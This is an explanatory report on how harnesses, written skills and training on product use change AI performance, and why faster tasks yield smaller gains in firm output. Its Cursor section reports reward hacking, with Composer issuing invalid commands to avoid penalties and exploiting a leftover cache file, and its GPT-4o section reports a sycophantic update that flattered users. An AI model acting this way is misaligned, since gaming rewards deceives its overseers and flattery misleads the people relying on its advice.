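The loop is an interpretation, and the survey did not test whether anyone's agent had improved. Only 4.8 per cent of answers mentioned building things for agents, and 2.7 per cent mentioned setting standards for their work. Respondents were not asked about either, so both may be more common. But only 8.9 per cent of the invited developers replied, and Microsoft's developers probably do more of this than most people. Choudhuri and colleagues also do not say who owns such records of a worker's judgement, which may affect how willing people are to write them.

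### Testing skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills written by people, across 18 pairings of a model with a harness. On average, skills raised the success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every pairing improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures that were rare in the model's training data.

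A weaker model with good instructions could also outperform a stronger one without them. MiniMax M3 succeeded on 53.0 per cent of tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, succeeded on at most 51.5 per cent without them.

The average gain is probably higher than a firm should expect, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and a firm can't choose its work that way.

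When Li and colleagues had agents write skills for themselves, the agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills at all. Some never opened the skills they had written. Others spent their effort on writing instead of the task, or followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7 per cent on the same benchmark with skills that a program optimised automatically, against 56.4 per cent with skills written by people, 45.5 per cent with none and 42.9 per cent with skills that the agent wrote unaided. People may therefore not need to write every skill themselves. But a program can optimise a skill only if it has some way to tell good results from bad, and the contract team has no way to do that until someone has worked out the right notice periods.

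### Measuring what a harness adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put all such additions on one scale by asking how much more computing power would have been needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a certain score with an addition, and a model without the addition would need *C*′ to reach that score, the *compute-equivalent gain* is *C*′/*C*.

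Toolformer was a small model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, adding the tools was therefore equivalent to increasing the training computing more than 20-fold. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. The extra training usually took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training, but some methods needed much more computing to run. Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers multiplied the computing needed for each use by about 200.

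These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Some of the methods, including Toolformer, changed the model's weights slightly, so they did more than add to a fixed model.

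More recent studies run one model in several harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9 per cent on a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. *OfficePrism* (2026) compared five harnesses on business tasks. With the same model, scores in the best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points, and in one case by 15.4. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

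Some of these differences must be due to chance, because an agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in three popular coding harnesses and then repeating many runs with nothing changed. On a set of 45 difficult tasks, swapping the harness typically changed 13 per cent of the outcomes, and rerunning the same harness typically changed the same share. On a larger set, most differences between two harnesses were within 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on one model and led one of them by 14 points on another.

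Chance alone would also produce a gap between the best and worst scores of five identical harnesses. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average gap is about 3.5 points. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the typical gap in *OfficePrism*, though probably not all of it.

Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain in task performance with a fixed model, although the amount of text the model processed nearly doubled. The developers presumably had a good reason for each change, so this result fits poorly with the view that capabilities accumulate gradually.

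The large gains from skills are compatible with the small gains from changing harness. A good skill gives a model information it did not have, whereas two competent coding harnesses give it much the same things to work with.

### One model with two scores

A far larger gap between harnesses appeared in September 2026, on a test called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. These are the best results from each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap remains when the setting is the same:

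| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. GPT-6 Astra did far better at the lowest setting with this added memory than at the highest setting without it.

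OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own figures for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

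The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore describe the same model on the same day. No training took place between them, so the difference cannot be progress over time. To measure progress, we have to compare different models in the same harness. Many news reports instead compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. That comparison combines the effect of a better model with that of a better memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had made this comparison.

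Whether the Provider Adapter adds anything to the model is debatable. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so one could equally say that the Standard harness takes away something they rely on. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A firm choosing a tool mostly needs the Provider Adapter score, if the product it buys includes those features.

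### An equation for what a firm adds

A firm can switch on a memory feature in a day, but teaching a tool the firm's own ways takes longer. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, proposes an equation for this slower process. In simplified notation, it is

d*F*/d*t* = λ*nuS*(1 − *F*) − μ*F*.

The left side is the rate at which *F* changes over time. The symbols mean:

- *F*: the share of the firm's own special kind of work on which the tool gives its full help to any user, however skilled
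- *n*: the number of senior staff, relative to the amount of work the firm has
- *u*: how intensively they use the tool, from 0 to 1
- *S*: their skill, where 1 is their full potential
- λ: the capture rate, or how readily the judgement they exercise through the tool becomes part of it, for example because the firm records their corrections
- μ: the renewal rate, at which new products, rules and technology make what the tool has learned out of date

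In an invented example, *F* = 0.2, *n* = 0.5, *u* = 0.3, *S* = 1, λ = 0.4 per year and μ = 0.05 per year. Over the first year, the tool gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.048 and loses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so *F* rises from 20 per cent to about 23.8 per cent. If the other numbers stay the same, *F* rises more slowly as less remains to be learned and more goes out of date, and it levels off at about 55 per cent. If the senior staff leave, the gains stop and *F* shrinks by about 5 per cent of its value each year.

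Catrinescu presents this as an assumption, and no data yet support it. Nobody has measured the capture rate. The paper lists it as "not identified" and sets it to zero in its main scenario, so *F* only falls there. The renewal rate of 0.03 is also an assumption. The equation's general shape is plausible, since firms run out of easy things to write down and written rules go out of date. But it makes every gain depend on senior staff using the tool, which fits Yahoo's project poorly because its skills came largely from existing documents. Under the assumption behind the equation, senior staff also lose practice as they use the tool.

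### Which additions last

A better model can make parts of a harness redundant. In 2023, asking a model to think "step by step" improved its results on many tests as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they reply, so users no longer have to ask. Parts of coding harnesses may also be becoming redundant. Claude Code gives the model long instructions and special tools for reading and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent gives it little more than a command line. Liu and Han found that, averaged over four models, the two harnesses' scores differed by only 0.2 points.

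*Harness-Bench* (2026) offers weak evidence that stronger models depend less on their harness. In one set of tests, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (correlation −0.57), but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

A better model can also make an addition more valuable. A written ten-step procedure, for example, is little help to a model that cannot follow it. Davidson and colleagues noted that some techniques worked only once models were large enough. In tests by Li and colleagues, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least from skills.

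Private information and permissions are likely to stay useful longest. Training on public text can't teach a model what the company's framework agreement says, and even a better model needs permission to open the contracts database. Skills are ordinary files, so a firm can also take them to another vendor. Yahoo already supplies the same set to two different assistants. The wording may need to change, because advice that made up for an old model's weakness can hinder a new one. When the vendor changes the model, the contract team can rerun its 20 test contracts with and without each skill and delete the skills that no longer help.

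## How use of a product feeds into training the next model

A vendor's new model may have learned partly from people who used the old one. This is the most direct way for small deployments to add up, because a correction one customer makes today could improve the next version for every customer. Developers publish little about how much customer use contributes to training, so the amount is hard to establish.

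### From a correction to a new version

If the vendor of the contract team's drafting tool wants to train a model on what lawyers do with the drafts, it first has to log each request, the draft and the lawyer's response. It then removes the records of customers who have not agreed to training, and records too poor to learn from, such as sessions in which someone was only trying out the tool.

The vendor then needs a signal that separates good drafts from bad ones. Records of which drafts users accept are free and plentiful, but a lawyer may accept a liability clause because it is right or because she did not read it. An edit is more informative because it shows what she wanted instead, though she may have changed the clause because of a phone call the tool had no record of. Ratings measure what people like. A paid expert who grades drafts against a written standard can catch a clause that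 looks fine but is wrong, but the expert's time costs far more than collecting user feedback.

Training changes the model's weights to favour the better outputs. Developers can train the model to imitate corrected text directly. When the data are acceptances or ratings, they mostly use *reinforcement learning*, which assigns each output a number called a *reward* and makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

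Testing and release come next. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for one feature of Copilot, its tool that suggests code to programmers. It runs the candidates on a set of test cases, and then GitHub and Microsoft engineers use the models in their daily work. The most promising go into an A/B test, in which GitHub sends a small share of real requests to the new model and compares the results.

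A new release changes how people use the product. If the new model writes better contract drafts, lawyers may give it harder contracts, and they could accept a smaller share of its drafts than before. The vendor's older records would then show how lawyers responded to the previous model doing easier work.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on accepted and rejected suggestions. According to Cursor, the model handled over 400 million requests a day, so the company had plenty of data.

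Cursor wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. One way to do this is to filter suggestions in the harness. In 2022 a programmer discovered that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 pieces of information, such as whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor preferred to change the model so that it would not produce the bad suggestions.

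In a simplified version of its method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor could raise this threshold to 40 per cent by setting the reward at 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. The real reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

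The training rule is

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *θ*)].

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *s* for the state of the programmer's code, *a* for what the model does (a particular suggestion, or none), *R* for the reward and *J* for the average reward. π is the probability that the model does *a* in state *s*. For each action, the training program calculates the change in the weights that would make that action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results. This makes the model more likely to repeat suggestions that programmers accept and less likely to repeat those they reject.

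The average is correct only if the actions came from the current version of the model. So after each change to the weights, Cursor had to send the new version to users and collect fresh responses, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. By contrast, most language model developers release a new version every few months.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This helps anyone who dislikes interruptions, but the improvement seems to come more from withholding unwanted suggestions than from a greater ability to write code.

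When the model wrongly withholds a code suggestion, the programmer has no chance to accept it. The model can learn to correct this mistake only if some randomness in its behaviour occasionally makes it show such suggestions.

In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports similar gains from its own custom models, with a 12 per cent rise in the acceptance rate and a 20 per cent rise in the number of characters that users accepted and kept. The second measure is better because it excludes code that users accept and then delete.

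### Training an agent on its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments, which reproduce a computer well but a person badly. This matters because much of an agent's work is finding out what a person wants. Training on real use removes the need to simulate that person.

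Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs its standard tests to check that the model has not become worse at something else. It can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came with 10.3 per cent less delay. These are again Cursor's own figures, without margins of error. They suggest a useful refinement but show no sign of a leap in ability.

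Jackson and colleagues give more detail about what went wrong. Composer works by issuing commands to read files and run programs. Training originally discarded any session with an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward again after monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

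Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this harder to do unnoticed, because people with a job to finish quickly object when the agent doesn't do it. This is plausible for broken commands, but much less so when users enjoy what the model is doing wrong.

### Paid judgement and a stock that wears out

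Clicks are cheap partly because they contain so little. For anything that takes expertise to judge, developers pay people to grade answers, write marking standards, audit results and deal with exceptions. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, treat this work as an investment in a stock of capability, which includes the standards and test sets as well as improvements to the model. Their equation is

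*k*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*k*ₜ + η*L*ₜ.

Each year the stock *k* loses a share δ that goes out of date and gains η*L*, where *L* is the amount of human evaluation and correction and η is how much stock each unit of that labour adds. If graders add 10 units a year and a fifth of the stock goes out of date each year, a stock that starts at zero grows to 10 units, then 18, then 24.4, and levels off at η*L*/δ = 50. At that level, all the graders' work goes into replacing what goes out of date.

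The stock goes out of date when a new version of the model makes old tests useless or customers start to bring different work. It also goes out of date when an organisation changes its mind about what a good answer is. If the contract team's company decides to accept a higher liability cap, every draft that the graders approved under the old policy becomes a bad example.

In the theory, a larger stock makes AI more reliable on tasks people already give it and lets them use it for tasks that were previously too risky. The drafting tool, for example, might handle only supply contracts until experts have graded enough leases. Each further hour spent grading one kind of task adds less than the one before, so graders move on to newer kinds. Productivity is proportional to *k*^γ, where *k* is the stock and γ is assumed to be between 0.02 and 0.08, so doubling the stock raises productivity by 1.4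 to 5.7 per cent.

Ansari and colleagues conclude that there is no "last mile", after which the human work is finished. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into it is

*s* = γδ / [γδ + (1 − α)(*r* + δ)],

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and *r* is the interest rate used to discount future gains. This is above zero whenever δ is. By drawing values at random from ranges they considered reasonable, they got a typical share of about 6 per cent. They did not estimate δ or γ from data.

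The conclusion depends heavily on the equation's assumption that only people can add to the stock. The formula for *s* does not include η, so tools that made graders ten times faster would leave the share unchanged. But if AI systems could add to the stock without people, the share would be smaller and could fall to zero. The theory's account of decay is more convincing, since it holds whether people or AI systems do the repairs. Ansari and colleagues refer to an online labour market's records as "our platform data", so at least some of them may have a commercial interest in demand for this work.

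### Why more use may add little

The loop does not necessarily give the vendor with the most users the best model, because the thousandth record of the same event adds much less than the first. If a vendor estimates how often lawyers accept a clause from 1,000 independent records, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 records it is about 0.3 points, and the extra precision will rarely change what the vendor does. More users help mainly with rare cases, such as an unusual lease that appears once in 10,000 contracts.

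The most valuable records are often unavailable for training. By default, OpenAI does not train on what business customers send to its models or get back, although they can opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on data from anyone who switches on Privacy Mode. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent staff from switching it off. Under terms like these, the contract team's corrections would probably never reach a training run, although the team could still write them into its own instructions.

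Consent rules also work only if the company enforces them. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers noticed a possible problem in 2026, while SpaceX was buying the company. An investigation does not establish that confidential data was misused, but reports like this may make customers less willing to share their data.

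Laboratories can also make training material without waiting for customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, in which an agent receives a working program with a large set of tests and deletes one feature. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it has succeeded. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor needed them because the model began to solve most of its training problems, and when every attempt at a task succeeds, training has no better attempt to reinforce.

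Cursor built Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. Engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built the training environments. Cursor claims in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Synthetic tasks have loopholes too. Composer 2.5, for example, recovered part of a deleted feature from a leftover cache file.

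Synthetic tasks work best where a program can check the answer. They are less useful for teaching a model when to interrupt someone or how long an explanation should be. Training on data from product use probably matters most for these judgments, and less for the ability to solve hard problems, which a laboratory can train on its own.

### What developers disclose

No large developer appears to disclose what share of its training signal comes from use of its products. Cursor comes closest. It says Grok 4.5's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", but does not give the total. For Composer 2.5, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

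European law also does not require developers to publish what share of their training data comes from users. The EU's AI Act requires them to summarise their training content, but *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a site that compares these summaries, notes that they give only broad ranges for the amount of data and a yes or no for each kind of source. A developer could complete the summary without revealing whether users supplied a thousandth of the data or a third. Many summaries are also poor. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the research group AIAL grades them from A+ to F for usefulness. It gives D+ to those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and found no summary for 46 models that it believes need one.

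Thumbs-up ratings from users can noticeably change how a model behaves, even though they take up almost no space beside trillions of tokens of text. The share of training data that comes from product use therefore does not measure how much that data influences the model.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing people ahead of giving good advice. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

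The update changed several things, including memory and how recent the training data was. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

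Users' ratings are a useful training signal, but giving them too much weight can lead a model to flatter users. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

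Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it among its release checks. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

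The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model that has learned to earn approval tends to do well on a measure of approval, even if its advice is bad. Cursor's agent was easier to correct because faulty code eventually fails, while someone who receives a flattering answer may never find out that it was bad.

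By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with its new version of GPT‑4o. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

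OpenAI also said that it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good, and give more weight to what its testers noticed. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before release. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, because they measure something that users' approval does not. But OpenAI could write them only once it knew what to look for, and it acknowledges that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

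## Why faster tasks do not become equal gains in output

Practice, better instructions and newer models can all speed up parts of the contract team's work without helping it finish more contracts. With the better model, the first three steps take 3.6 hours per contract instead of 8, but senior review still limits the team to 20 contracts a week.

The team could even finish fewer contracts. Suppose the machine's drafts read smoothly but contain errors that junior staff rarely made, so the senior lawyers need 2.5 hours per contract instead of 2 to catch them. In their 40 hours a week, they could then get through only 16 contracts instead of 20. Each contract would still take only 6.1 hours of work, compared with 10 without the tool, so the timesheets would show a large saving even though the team's output had fallen by a fifth.

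At 20 contracts a week, the tool frees 88 hours among staff other than the senior lawyers. If they spend those hours waiting for the senior lawyers, the company gains nothing. If the company gives them other work or employs fewer people, it gets the same 20 contracts at a lower cost. If everyone on the team could review contracts, the team's 200 hours a week would be enough for nearly 36. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain on one task that appears in final output. With the same tool, this team's pass-through can range from none of the gain to all of it.

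### Weak links

Economists also call a bottleneck like senior review a weak link. Michael Kremer and Charles Jones developed the idea long before language models, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) are among those who have since applied it to AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, report a simple limit that Jones derived. If a share *s* of spending goes on tasks that AI then takes over completely, output can rise by a factor of at most

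1/(1 − *s*).

If we count hours as spending, the first three steps make up 80% of the contract team's work, so automating them can raise output at most fivefold, to 100 contracts a week. The team could reach that limit only if every member spent all their time on review. Similarly, automating half of a job can at most double output, however good the AI is.

Output also depends on quality, since a mistake at one step can spoil good work at all the others. Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to AI. In the simplest version, the quality of the product equals the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. If the contract team does each of its four steps properly 95 per cent of the time, about 81 per cent of contracts come out right. If a faster tool lowers extraction to 85 per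 cent, only about 73 per cent of contracts come out right. To get back to 81 per cent, the team would have to raise each of the other three steps to almost 99 per cent.

Because the accuracy rates of the steps multiply, a better tool also helps most when a team's other steps are already accurate. Raising extraction from 95 to 99 per cent adds 3.4 percentage points to the share of correct contracts when the other steps are each 95 per cent accurate, but only about 2 points when they are each 80 per cent accurate. The team might therefore gain more from using some of the 88 freed hours to check drafts before they reach the senior lawyers than from using them to produce more drafts.

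### Coding gains at 718 firms

Across many occupations, the measured benefit of AI shrinks as studies move closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and reports productivity gains of about 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers observe a change they did not arrange. It also reports that traditional companies often reorganised very little, even when individual workers became more productive.

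To see what happens between a worker's task and a firm's output, researchers need records of every step, which software companies keep. A programmer saves a small change as a *commit*, then bundles commits into a *pull request*, which colleagues review before the code joins the product. Project software tracks *issues*, the jobs the team has agreed to do, and marks each as resolved once its code is in use.

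Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used such records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. Their data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, and Chen and Stratton compared the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or never. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some firms much longer than others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

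Coding assistants, which suggest code as people work, increased lines of code by 12 per cent, commits by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, and all three increases were significant.

Final output hardly changed after firms adopted agents. Chen and Stratton measured it by the number of issues resolved and the number of *epics* (whole projects or features) completed. Both rose slightly, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent. Because a simple count would miss any shift to bigger issues, Chen and Stratton also trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change.

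Firms did not clearly use the gain to cut staff either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 per cent. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so some firms may have produced the same software with noticeably fewer engineers.

The lack of a significant rise in output does not show that output stayed flat. The data are compatible with a gain of up to about 12 per cent, roughly half the 23 per cent gain in pull requests. They do rule out the assumption behind many forecasts that a 30 per cent gain in coding gives a firm 30 per cent more software.

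Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Similarly, the contract team's senior lawyers need 2.5 hours to review a machine draft.

### From lines of code to apps that people use

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a programmer from the same year might have been using AI privately. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work under a programmer's supervision, and autonomous agents that work alone and submit a pull request.

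Together, the three generations raised commits by 180 per cent, the number of projects a programmer worked on by 50 per cent, and releases (finished versions for others to use) by 30 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Programmers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23 per cent more commits. But this timing would not explain why the effect shrinks at nearly every stage.

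Demirer and colleagues describe the shrinkage with a formula. If one layer of the work grows by a factor *A*, while the human effort at the next layer stays the same, the next layer grows by

*G* = [*θA*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*θ* is an *elasticity*, which means that, for small changes, a 1 per cent increase in the lower layer raises the next one by *θ* per cent. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is zero, extra code can't make up for it at all, as in the contract team. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. The third column below shows the formula's result at each layer with these values, starting from the measured rise in lines of code.

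| Layer | Autocomplete, measured (%) | Autocomplete, formula (%) | Interactive agents, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | (starting value) | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 54 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, so autocomplete has already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. Extra lines alone could raise the number of changed files by at most 59 per cent, but interactive agents raised it by 187 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later steps, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process.

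The formula fits well, but it is a loose description. It uses two adjustable numbers to fit five results and assumes that both numbers are the same at every layer. The figures would look much the same if reviewers were overwhelmed or if most of the extra code was not worth releasing, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure review times. The estimated rise in releases also varied by product, from close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent to 29 per cent for users of Claude Code.

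A blog post with the same title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to the results. If a share *P* of the work becomes *S* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *P* + *P*/*S*) times as fast. The post puts *P* at about a third for each generation of tools, which would limit the total gain to about 50 per cent however fast coding becomes. However, its calculation for autonomous agents uses the combined figures of 180 and 30 per cent, and the 30 per cent includes nothing for autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. The similar values of *P* are therefore weak evidence that better tools leave the same part of the work unaffected.

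Software also needs users. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to around 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But Demirer and colleagues found no growth in the total use that each month's new apps and extensions attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings for Apple and by downloads for Android and Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have too little time to find and try them, in which case the last bottleneck is outside the software industry.

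### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records for 802 developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

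AI was probably not responsible for the whole rise. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and put the gain at 1.46 times. The gain began with a jump of about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest came over months of use. In code repositories created since 2022, the gain was 44 per cent. In older ones, it was 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

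Targets tempt people to inflate the number that their managers watch, so the researchers looked for signs that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But the researchers had no data on releases or resolved issues. The company doubled an intermediate product, as the contract team would if it doubled its drafts, and outsiders can't tell how much more useful software its customers received. The company also paid for the increase, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

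The company's number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 per cent.

### Why reviewers slow down

He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 per cent more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

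This differs from what Chen and Stratton found, and the remedy depends on which explanation applies. If more changes need revision, the code is causing extra work, and the remedy is a better tool or a check before the code reaches a reviewer. If the code is no worse but reviewers have twice as much of it, the company needs more reviewers. Both could be true in different places. Chen and Stratton's estimates cover many firms and compare each firm's reviews before and after adoption, so they include delays to code that people wrote themselves. The study by He and colleagues compared AI-written code with other code inside one company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI.

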